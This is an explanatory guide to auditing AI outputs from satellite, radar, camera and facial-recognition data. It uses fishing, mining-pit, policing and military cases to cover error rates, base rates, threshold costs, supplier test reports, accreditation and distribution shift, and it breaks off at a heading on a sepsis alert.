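# Auditing AI analysis of sensor and monitoring data before relying on it

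## How sensor data becomes an AI output, and what an audit checks

An AI system can turn satellite images, surveillance video, radio signals or patient-monitor readings into a detection, an alert, a measurement or a written report. An audit is a documented check, made before anyone acts on these outputs, of whether they are accurate enough for a stated decision. Someone other than the system's builder carries it out. The decision matters because a map accurate enough to estimate how much fishing goes on in a region may be far too rough for prosecuting a captain.

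Organisations use AI to analyse sensor data mostly because there is so much of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, 2022) described AI as the basis of the next software for reviewing the footage. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, reported in 2026 that it had added over 200 of them in two years. The objects of interest are also tiny. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* that they make up 0.00002% of the field of view, a figure he said he had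 blurred on purpose. That is 20 pixels in an image of 100 million.

### From image to decision

Military processing chains are mostly secret, but one civilian chain is open enough to follow. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) mapped ships and offshore structures in the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Global Fishing Watch, the organisation behind much of that work, publishes the data with a long list of known faults.

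The first stage is capture, and later stages cannot recover a boat that the sensor misses. The ship detections come from Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites. Unlike an ordinary camera, radar works at night and through most cloud. When both satellites were running, they imaged a given stretch of coast about every six days, so they did not record what happened there between passes. The images have a resolution of roughly 20 metres, and Global Fishing Watch acknowledges that it misses most vessels under 15 metres. A small metal boat may still return a strong echo where a wooden one of the same size does not, and rough water hides both.

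Calibration then converts raw detector readings into physical units such as brightness or temperature. NASA's *Data Processing Levels* sets out the usual stages, from Level 0 (raw data at full resolution) through Level 1 (calibrated data), Level 2 (derived quantities such as ground elevation) and Level 3 (values on a uniform grid) to Level 4 (model output). Moving up the levels discards information. *Data Product Creation*, from the crop-sensing project TERRA-REF, adapts NASA's levels so that users can recover the raw data from Level 1a, which keeps the calibration figures alongside the readings, but not from Level 1b, where the readings have already been converted. Users often have no access to the lower levels. ESA's *Processing Levels* lists only Levels 1C and 2A as open to users of data from Sentinel-2, the European camera satellites, so outsiders have to take the earlier steps on trust,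 with the help of the quality report on each product.

Calibration can also be wrong for a long time. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps the Landsat satellite archive, describes one such case in *Landsat Collection 2 Level-1 Data*. A heat band on Landsat 5 was corrected in 2010, but specialists later found that every reading since the start of 1997 was still off by about a third of a degree. The same scene downloaded before and after such a fix gives different numbers, so an auditor needs to know the processing version as well as the date of the image. Correcting for the atmosphere also uses data that the satellite never recorded. USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Reflectance* lists water vapour, ozone, airborne particles and ground elevation among the inputs. Where images remain uneven, a classifier may put the same kind of ground into different classes, as *Spatial, Temporal,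 and Geometric Fusion for Remote Sensing Images* (2024) illustrates.

Next, software assigns each pixel a position on the map. It compares the image with ground control points, which are landmarks with known positions, and uses an elevation model to correct the distortion that hills cause. USGS puts a Landsat scene in its top grade, Tier 1, if it lines up with other images to within a root mean square error of 12 metres. This is a kind of average, so single points can be further out. Scenes that miss this accuracy because of cloud or too few control points go into Tier 2, where they match Tier 1 for brightness but not for position. According to ESA's *Level-1C Product Formatting*, Sentinel-2 images go through a similar correction using a coarse elevation model with 90-metre spacing, and the software resamples them to a fixed grid. Tall buildings are especially hard to place. *High-Resolution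 Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (2023) reports that roofs appear in different positions depending on the viewing angle, and that the accurate elevation data needed to correct this do not exist for the whole world. Any error in the elevation model or the camera model passes into the corrected image, according to *Semantic Labeling of Large-Area Geographic Regions Using Multi-View and Multi-Date Satellite Images* (2020). A 15-metre shift could lead an analyst to identify the wrong one of two neighbouring buildings as the weapons store, though it would hardly affect a count of ships.

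The AI models come in only at this stage. Paolo and colleagues trained three neural networks, which between them find objects and estimate their length, sort fixed structures into oil, wind and other, and sort vessels into fishing and non-fishing. The networks reduce each detected object to a table row with a position, a length and some scores, and nearly everything else is discarded. Global Fishing Watch does not classify objects within a kilometre of the shore, because rocks and uncertain coastlines cause model errors, or in much of the Arctic and Antarctic, because of sea ice. An empty patch of map in these areas therefore doesn't show whether ships were present.

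The next step is to combine the detections with data from other sources. Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Paolo and colleagues matched 53 billion AIS positions to the radar detections and concluded that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked, which radar images alone could not have shown. Global Fishing Watch's *Ask the Expert* explains that matching is difficult because one image may contain several vessels, some without AIS, while other vessels broadcast but don't appear in the image. An unmatched ship is also not necessarily hiding anything. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia were in waters with poor satellite reception, and Paolo and colleagues allow that many of them may have been broadcasting.

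A database lookup then attaches a name, a flag and perhaps a fishing licence. Global Fishing Watch draws on more than 40 registries. In its own example, a ship named Gabu Reefer appears under three separate identity records because its broadcast details changed between 2012 and 2023. The flag comes from the first three digits of a number that operators type in by hand, often wrongly. A missing licence may mean only that the registry copy is out of date.

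The last steps are the report and the decision. By then, a ship may appear only as a coloured dot on a map. Users who download a region from the public map do not receive the length estimates or scores, which are on a separate data page, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR*. NGA, by contrast, began in 2025 to mark reports as "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence), with a grid that shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or did both. Whitworth's reason, quoted in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, was that commanders should be able to ask further questions. The person who then sends a patrol boat or opens an inquiry adds a judgement about intent and consequences, usually without having looked at the image.

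### What being wrong means

A detection is a claim that a particular kind of object was at a particular place and time. It can be wrong because nothing was there, because the object was something else, or because it was elsewhere. Radar noise and rocks produce false ship detections. Pleasure craft in Norwegian fjords can be labelled as fishing boats.

An alert adds a rule about what deserves attention, and that rule can fail even when the underlying observation is sound. Global Fishing Watch flags a ship as having probably switched off its AIS if its signal is missing for at least 12 hours, the gap begins at least 50 nautical miles from shore in an area of good reception, and satellites received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before the gap. The gap may be real but caused by a broken transmitter. Alerts can also come too late to be useful, and an auditor who only counts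 correct and incorrect alerts will miss this.

Measurements are rarely exact, so the auditor checks how far off they are and whether the errors lean in one direction. The ship lengths estimated by Paolo and colleagues have an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² describes the fit across all the ships and doesn't give a margin of error in metres for any one of them. Errors may also cluster in certain conditions. USGS's *Landsat 8-9 OLI/TIRS Collection 2 Level-2 Science Products* warns of a known error in surface temperature near clouds, which a good average over clear sky would hide.

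A sentence in a written report can contain several claims, and each needs its own check. For example, the invented sentence "Three trawlers entered the reserve on Tuesday night to fish" includes a number, a type of vessel, a place, a time and a purpose. The first four could be correct even if the purpose is a guess.

### Counting errors

There is a standard way to count detections and alerts. As an invented example, suppose a system examines 1,000 patches of sea, 50 of which actually contain a vessel.

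| | Vessel there | No vessel there |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports a vessel** | 45 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) |
| **System reports nothing** | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 931 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real vessels that the system reports, here 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of empty patches on which the system correctly reports nothing, here 931 of 950, or 98 per cent. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of reports that are correct, here 45 of 64, or about 70 per cent. Precision falls when vessels are rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

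Plain accuracy, the share of all patches that the system gets right, is 97.6 per cent in this example. People like to advertise this figure, but it is the least useful of the measures, because a program that never reported a vessel would score 95 per cent. Real systems also show a gap between accuracy and detection rate. Paolo and colleagues report an accuracy above 97 per cent for identifying objects, but a detection rate above 70 per cent for 25-metre vessels, so the system could miss nearly three in ten vessels of that size.

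All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the system reports something. Raising it normally removes false positives and adds misses. According to Global Fishing Watch, the fishing label on the public map uses two cut-offs. A score of 0.9 or more means "likely fishing", 0.1 or less means "likely non fishing", and anything between counts as unknown. Lowering the upper cut-off to 0.8 may increase the number of vessels labelled "likely fishing" even if the model and the vessels' activity stay the same, so a sensitivity quoted without its threshold is hard to use.

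### Three questions that people run together

An audit checks whether the model tests well in general, whether it works in this use, and whether this particular output is right. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another.

A model with excellent published figures can still be unsuitable for a particular job. Suppose a coastal state wants to use a vessel-detection model to count its own fishing boats, which are mostly wooden and 12 to 18 metres long. Global Fishing Watch says that many industrial fishing vessels measure between 10 and 20 metres and that the model's recall drops quickly in that range. The count would therefore be far too low, even though the published figures are accurate. The same model might do very well for a port authority interested in tankers. Similarly, a model with a mediocre overall score can suit a narrow job on which it happens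 to be strong.

Even if the system suits the use and 95 per cent of its alerts in these waters are correct, one alert in 20 is false, and the overall rate doesn't show which one. Checking a particular alert takes evidence about that case, such as the image itself, the ship's track, data from a second sensor or a phone call to the registry. A high score from the model is weak evidence because it comes from the same process that produced the alert. Global Fishing Watch tells users to inspect the track by hand when apparent fishing lies on the edge of a protected area, since the ship may have fished outside and barely crossed the line. Starboard's *Matching satellite vessel detections to AIS*, a vendor's help page, tells users to expect false detections in almost every satellite footprint.

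One confirmed case doesn't prove that the system works. If an inspector boards a flagged ship and finds an illegal catch, that is slight evidence that the next alert will be correct, but no evidence about the ships the system missed.

### Who does the checking

Developers test their own models, and mostly answer the general question. Suppliers may also bring in another firm to help. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the satellite company Maxar, which is under contract to deliver detections to NGA within hours of capture, works with Enabled Intelligence on model validation. This provides a second check, though Enabled Intelligence is Maxar's own partner.

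An accrediting body assesses a model against a common standard. NGA has piloted a scheme that evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. Whitworth named accuracy, precision and locational error among its concerns in GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. The user organisation is better placed to find out whether the system works on its own data, and its staff are usually the only people who can check an individual output in time. An outside auditor with access can check whether the model meets the standard, whether it works on the organisation's data and whether individual outputs are correct.

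Independence matters even when everyone acts in good faith. Whoever builds a system tends to choose the test images, the threshold and the rule for what counts as a hit. The test images often come from the same pool of data that trained the model, so the test shares that data's blind spots. The builder may also have a contract at stake. NGA runs the imagery side of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, and also uses its detections and set up the accreditation pilot. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" but gives no test figures. The claim may well be true, but an outsider would need the test images and the thresholds to check it. An auditor who receives only the finished detections can look for false positives among them but can't find the misses, which are in the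 images where the system reported nothing.

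## Setting the accuracy a decision needs

Before anyone looks at the system's results, the auditor writes down the claim people want to rely on, the action that would follow, the consequences of each kind of error, and the error rates that would rule out reliance. People who have already seen the results or paid for the system can easily convince themselves that a limit the system happens to meet is strict enough.

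A dispute among British police shows why the limits should be set first. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that their software for searching custody photos was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. After the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the score needed for a match, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were good. If the council had first agreed how many leads it would give up to avoid one wrong match, it could have checked the new setting against that figure.

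The US Environmental Protection Agency's planning guide (EPA, 2006) already has teams set tolerable error rates before they collect data, as does ASTM's standard for waste management (ASTM, 2023). EPA warns against arbitrary limits, such as 5 per cent for one type of error and 20 per cent for the other. It advises teams to start with strict limits and relax them only after weighing the consequences. Teams also choose a baseline assumption, which they keep unless the data convince them otherwise. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly relying on a system is usually worse than testing it for another month, so an auditor would normally start by assuming that it isn't good enough.

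Measurements also need an error limit, which matters most near the threshold at which the action changes. If a permit allows someone to clear two hectares, an error of a tenth of a hectare could change the decision for a site of 2.05 hectares but not for a site of ten. EPA accepts more errors in a "gray region" next to the threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm. The auditor has to state in advance how wide that region is.

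### What an alert is worth

Suppose an environment agency watches a large forest for illegal mining pits. Every month an AI system examines 100,000 satellite image tiles, and 200 of them contain a pit. The system has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Each alert identifies a tile as containing a pit, and the agency sends a drone to look. A false alert wastes a flight, while a miss lets the digging go on for at least another month.

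The system finds 90 per cent of the 200 pits, which is 180, and misses 20. It also raises false alerts on 1 per cent of the 99,800 empty tiles, which is 998. Of the 1,178 alerts, 180 are correct, so precision is about 15 per cent. Precision is this low because empty tiles outnumber pits by 499 to 1. Someone who hears only "99 per cent specificity" may wrongly expect nearly every alert to be right.

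The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same system does very differently in a forest where pits are ten times more common or ten times rarer.

| Tiles with a pit | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

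The number of false alerts is nearly the same in all three forests, since almost all the tiles are empty in each. For half of its alerts to be correct with 200 pits, the system could raise only 180 false ones, which requires a specificity of 99.82 per cent. An auditor can do this calculation before testing starts, given a reasonable estimate of the base rate.

Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, shows a similar contrast in practice. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, a precision of 99.5 per cent, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces, giving a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. When the British Transport Police later tried the technology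 at London railway stations, they scanned more than 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was also 0.0003 per cent, but one alert is far too few to estimate precision at stations. The alert count also can't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed them.

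### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The forest system classifies 98,982 of the 100,000 tiles correctly, an accuracy of just under 99 per cent. As with the patches of sea, a program that never reported anything would score higher, at 99.8 per cent.

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alert as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three AI conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Auditors will therefore often see accuracy figures in a supplier's evidence.

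Other single figures can also mislead, depending on the total used to calculate them. During a trial of live facial recognition, police in Western Australia reported eight incorrect alerts in more than 905,000 scans, or 0.0009 per cent, according to the Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. But the system produced only 209 alerts, so nearly 4 per cent of them were wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs this higher rate, while the rate per scan matters to people walking past the camera.

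Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure". It cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. Under that limit, the Metropolitan Police could have had almost 3,000 false alerts from the three million faces it scanned, against 2,067 true ones, in which case most of its alerts would have been wrong. A limit on false alerts per face scanned therefore also needs a minimum precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

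### Choosing a threshold

However good an algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap, as CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, notes about airport passenger screening. The same goes for tiles with and without a pit. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the choice trades misses against false alerts. Expected cost puts both errors on one scale:

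expected cost per tile = (base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss) + [(1 − base rate) × false alert rate × cost of a false alert]

The miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the false alert rate is 1 minus specificity. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the formula by counting only the extra cost of being wrong, so a flight that finds a pit adds no cost. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) recommends keeping base rates and costs as separate terms so readers can see which affects the answer more.

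Say a wasted flight costs €200 and another month of digging does €10,000 of damage, so a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alert. At the setting described above, the expected cost is 0.002 × 0.1 × €10,000 plus 0.998 × 0.01 × €200, or about €4 a tile and €400,000 a month. Here is how that compares with a higher and a lower threshold, again with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alerts | Monthly cost |
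|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 60 | 100 | €620,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 20 | 998 | €400,000 |
| Low | 97% | 95% | 6 | 4,990 | €1,058,000 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest, even though 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong. Doing nothing would cost €2 million. But in the forest with only 20 pits, the middle threshold costs about €220,000 a month, compared with €200,000 for doing nothing, so the agency would be better off ignoring the alerts.

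If the scores are calibrated, the agency can calculate the threshold directly. Calibrated means that a fifth of the tiles with a score of 0.2 contain a pit, and so on up the scale. The agency should send a drone whenever the chance of a pit is at least 1/(1 + β), where β is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alert. With β at 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to allocating donor kidneys, where it treats a miss as half as bad as a false positive, and gets a threshold of two-thirds. An AI model's raw scores may not be calibrated, in which case the auditor has to compare total costs at several thresholds, as in the table.

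The best threshold changes when the base rate or the consequences of errors change, but organisations often leave the old one in place. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes HIV tests whose manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began to use the tests to diagnose people, although wrongly telling someone that they may have HIV is very different from throwing away a pint of good blood. They also stayed the same across groups in which the estimated number of infected people ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000.

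Costs also depend on how many alerts people can handle. *Partial VOROS* (2025) first sets limits on precision and the number of alerts, then looks for the cheapest threshold within those limits. If the agency can fly only 1,500 checks a month, it can't use the low threshold, which would produce over 5,000 alerts. Suppose also that the system would replace patrols that find half the pits and leave €1 million of damage a month. At 1,500 alerts, the system does better than the patrols if it finds more than about 64 per cent of the pits.

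The agency can now write in the last line of its record that a sensitivity below 80 per cent or more than 1,500 alerts a month would rule out reliance. It starts with limits stricter than the break-even point, as EPA advises. With 200 pits, the cap on alerts is equivalent to a specificity of about 98.7 per cent. The record also states the threshold in use, because the limits apply only to that threshold. The auditor then has to estimate the real rates from a sample of tiles, including tiles without an alert, because people tend to overlook misses more than false alerts.

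### When misses are worse, and when false alerts are

In nuclear safeguards, a false alert usually takes an inspector some time to review the footage, while a miss could mean that a state has removed nuclear material unnoticed. Sokolov (2021) therefore said in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, a presentation for the International Atomic Energy Agency, that AI for surveillance video needs "to penalize false-negatives". That is a reason to set a low alert threshold, but he also listed false alarms among the problems.

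When an event is very rare, a low threshold can produce so many false alerts that people neglect the real ones. Swets and colleagues note that cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce more false alerts than anyone can deal with, although weighing "lives versus dollars" seems to call for a very low one. Frequent false warnings in the cockpit can teach pilots to ignore real warnings or respond to them slowly. Swets and colleagues report that US aviation officials once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the devices distracted pilots and controllers so badly.

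When alerts lead to arrests, a false alert can be a worse error than a missed one. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a face search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in an American jail after a false match, her lawyers say. Errors may also fall mostly on one group. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, the BBC reports. The force called the sample very small, and ten cases do prove little, but an auditor who sets an error limit for each group beforehand will know to collect more cases.

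The use of force is an even clearer case, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. If a commander considers such a strike 99 times as bad as missing a real target, the rule gives a threshold of 99 per cent.

The same output can support one action and not another. The forest system's alerts are right about 15 per cent of the time, which is reliable enough to justify sending a drone but far too unreliable to justify arresting a landowner. The audit record therefore needs a separate limit for each action. Under Western Australia's rules, for example, a live facial recognition alert is not enough on its own for an arrest.

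### Costs that nobody wants to price

Every decision threshold implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, whether or not anyone states it. This is true even of decisions where many people object to using a cost formula because nobody can put a price on a life or on six months in jail. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* reports that many doctors say they would give some patients anti-clotting drugs if the chance of a blood clot in the lung were as low as 5 to 10 per cent. By the 1/(1 + β) rule, these doctors are treating a missed clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary course of drugs. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that decision makers in health care make this trade "knowingly or unknowingly", and are often unaware of the ratio or reluctant to reveal it.

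Essex Police's choice of threshold also implies a limit on how many false alarms it would accept to find one more wanted person. The force uses a setting of 55, and its scientific adviser said that lowering it to 51 would bring 1.7 per cent more identifications, which was "not necessarily worth" 0.23 per cent more false alarms. The document doesn't say what these are percentages of. Suppose they are shares of the people on the watchlist and of everyone else who walks past, and that one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list. Among 100,000 people, the lower setting would then find about two more wanted people and raise about 230 more false alarms. Rejecting that setting implies that finding one wanted person is worth less than about 135 false alarms. That may well be sensible, but the public can't discuss it until someone works out the number.

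The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the implied trade-off is a good one, or that the people harmed by the errors would accept it. Nor does the arithmetic require anyone to treat every harm as tradable. A legislature can forbid arrests based on an alert alone, however many suspects get away. The auditor then treats the ban as a fixed limit and compares the harms only for thresholds that comply with it.

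No one has to put an exact figure on the harm of each error, either. Swets and colleagues point out that a rough ratio between the two harms is enough. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* reports its results for seven ratios between 0.1 and 9. In the forest example, the middle threshold does the least harm overall of the three at any ratio from about 23 to 285. An official who thinks a missed pit is 30 times as bad as a wasted flight can therefore agree on the threshold with a campaigner who thinks it is 200 times as bad.

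## Judging whether earlier test results apply to the present use

The environment agency requires the system to find at least 80 per cent of the mining pits and raise no more than 1,500 alerts a month. The supplier sends a test report with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, which would meet both requirements. But the supplier measured those rates on particular images with a particular version of the model, and they apply to the agency's forest only if the test conditions were similar to those of the agency's use. Reading the report closely may take a day, and it can prevent months of testing an unsuitable system.

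### Reading a supplier's test report

The auditor first checks what the supplier tested. The supplier may have tested only the model, on neat cloud-free images, whereas the agency will receive alerts from a whole processing chain that also cuts images into tiles, places them on a map and discards some. The auditor then checks which images were used in the test. A model can do well on images from its own training set by more or less memorising them, so *Validation and verification*, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to test a tool on data that was not used to train it. It is easy to break this rule by accident with satellite images, because two pictures of the same valley taken a week apart are almost identical, and a model trained on one can do well on the other largely from memory.

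| Question | What to ask for | Answer that should stop the audit |
|---|---|---|
| What did the supplier test? | A description of the chain from raw image to alert | A different kind of output, or only part of the chain |
| On whose data? | Places, dates and sensors, and how the supplier kept test images apart from training images | The supplier won't say, or the two sets overlap |
| When, and which version? | Version number, test date and a list of later changes | The model has changed and nobody has retested it |
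| At what threshold? | Error counts at several thresholds | No threshold, or one that the agency won't use |
| What counted as the right answer? | The rule for a hit, and who decided | The system's own earlier outputs |
| In which conditions? | Counts of hits, misses and false alerts for each condition | Percentages with no counts behind them |
| Who tested it? | Names, contracts and a test plan written beforehand | The supplier ran several tests and shows only the best |

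Stopping the audit means telling the agency not to rely on the system until the supplier gives a better answer. The supplier can often do so within days by sending the missing counts. A test run by the supplier's own staff is a reason to ask for the raw results, but not to stop the audit, since most tests are run that way.

The auditor should take particular care over the threshold, because a supplier can quote two true figures that no single setting achieves. For example, the forest system in the earlier cost table has a sensitivity of 97 per cent at the low threshold and a specificity of 99.9 per cent at the high one. The auditor should also look for precision and recall rather than accuracy, which the College of Policing tells police forces not to use for tools that classify or predict.

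An average also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose four-fifths of the pits in the supplier's test images were photographed in the dry season. The model found 95 per cent of those, but only 70 per cent of those photographed in the wet season, when pits fill with water and look like ponds. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 per cent. In the agency's rainiest months, 70 per cent of the pits look as they do in the wet-season images, so the expected sensitivity is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70, or 77.5 per cent. That is below the agency's limit, even though the supplier's figure is correct and the model is the same. The agency can do this calculation only if the supplier gives separate results for each season.

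### What an accreditation covers

Some systems come with a certificate as well as a test report. The best-known scheme for satellite imagery is the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM, pronounced "A-GAME"), the NGA pilot mentioned earlier. Whitworth announced it to reporters in August 2024. He said that a model's misidentification might lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. The pilot was to cover generative AI as well as ordinary computer vision, and he hoped it would lead to common standards across the Defense Department.

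According to NGA (2024), the assessors look at how a developer built and tested a model. They don't check the model's later detections. The announcement gives no minimum accuracy.

The scheme began slowly, with Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reporting two accredited models, one used by NGA's Maven programme and one built by another part of the intelligence community. NGA had also settled the criteria for its model card, a document describing what a model is for and how its developers tested it. Whitworth wanted the process to be quick, unlike the "onerous" security approval that government software needs.

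In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to industry with a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", in which companies go through a 90-day process. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win government contracts. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives 21 July as the closing date. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, said at the same conference that the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself.

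This kind of accreditation is useful because it makes it more likely that the developer kept training and test images apart, counted errors properly and recorded the results, all of which an outside auditor would struggle to check alone. But a developer can test a mediocre model very carefully, and a well-run test of aircraft detection over deserts does not show how well the model will detect trucks under trees. Buyers may forget this when they see the phrase "vetted for operational use". Ninety days is probably enough to examine documents and rerun tests on stored images, but a live test of that length would cover only about one season. Accrediting a vision model also does not check the records that people combine with its detections. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed such records for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

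An auditor who receives an accredited model should ask for the model card and the test results behind it, check that the version offered is the one that was accredited, and compare the test conditions with the agency's own.

### Why results change from one use to another

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it now receives. Sometimes only the base rate differs. If pits look the same in a second forest but are ten times rarer, the auditor can put the new base rate into the precision formula without running another test. More often, the objects or their surroundings look different. That changes sensitivity and specificity, and the auditor can't calculate the new values without measurements from similar conditions. Both kinds of shift can also occur together. For example, a forest with few pits may have only small ones, which are harder to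 see.

A change of location is the most obvious reason earlier test results may not apply. A model that learned to recognise pits against red soil may miss them in grey gravel, and it may report every pond as a pit in areas where people farm fish. Accuracy can also change with the season in the same forest, because leaves fall, land floods and a low sun casts longer shadows.

A change of sensor can be harder to notice, since the images may look much the same to a person. Taylor reports that Maxar's detections for NGA draw on images from its own satellites and from those of its partner Satellogic. Testing the model on one company's images wouldn't establish how well it works on the other's, so an auditor would want separate results for each fleet. Even a single satellite can give different numbers after its operators correct its calibration, as happened with the Landsat 5 heat band.

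Where the data concern people, the population may differ from the one the tool was trained or tested on. The College of Policing says, for example, that an algorithm trained on domestic abuse cases might not work accurately for female perpetrators or male victims. It points out that anyone who is scarce in the training data is at risk of bias, not only minorities in the general population. It recommends dividing the test data by group and comparing the results. A police force that bought the tool ready-made and has no access to the code may be unable to fix a problem it finds.

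A model update makes old test results out of date, just as a change in the data does. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER, which lets troops create a new image-recognition model in hours or days instead of months. This speed is useful to a unit facing an unfamiliar vehicle, but it also means that a model may be in use before anyone has had time to test it properly. An accreditation of last year's model would be little evidence that the new one works. The auditor should ask whether the supplier can change the model remotely, and whether the agency will find out.

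Camouflage and deception differ from the other causes because somebody is trying to make the system fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. A sound test on vehicles in the open could therefore greatly overstate performance against an enemy who hides its vehicles.

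False data can be worse than missing data, because operators usually know when a signal has been jammed, but if an opponent replaces it with a false one, the system carries on with the wrong input. Damien Tyrrell of the drone maker Shield AI made this point about satellite navigation at the 2026 conference, according to SpaceWatch.Global, and other speakers on his panel complained that they could not test systems against such interference at home. Auditors should therefore expect little evidence of how systems perform under deception, and a supplier who reports no failures of this kind may never have tested for them.

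### Project Maven

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for military image recognition come from Project Maven, which identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

The Military Times figures are useful as a warning about weather, since the machine's rate in bad conditions was less than half its overall rate. They would fail several rows of the table above as evidence for a particular decision. The article doesn't give the number of images, the threshold or a list of objects, and it isn't clear whether the percentages count missed objects, wrong labels or both. The article also doesn't give the human analysts' rate in bad weather, which may also have been much lower, so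 the gap between people and machine in those conditions is unknown.

The comparison also leaves out how many images the system and an analyst can each examine. A system that recognises 60 per cent of objects could still be useful for searching images that no analyst would have time to open, provided a person checks what it finds. But that recognition rate would be a poor reason to take analysts off the images they already study.

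The figures are now old, and Maven's models have very likely improved since. It is hard to say by how much, because the newer public figures measure other things. Whitworth told his audience in May 2025 that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, and he called speed "the best way to measure what kind of a year you're having". *National Security Space Programs*, Markham's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee, reported over 30,000 active users, up from the 20,000 Whitworth had given ten months earlier. Military commands had told NGA that Maven cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent "in some cases". None of these figures shows how often the detections are right. Widespread use is weak evidence of accuracy at best, since commanders may value a fast system without being able to count what it misses.

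A smaller American case shows why a system's own confidence can't substitute for test results that apply to the present use. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data, according to Military Times.

### The Epic sepsis alert

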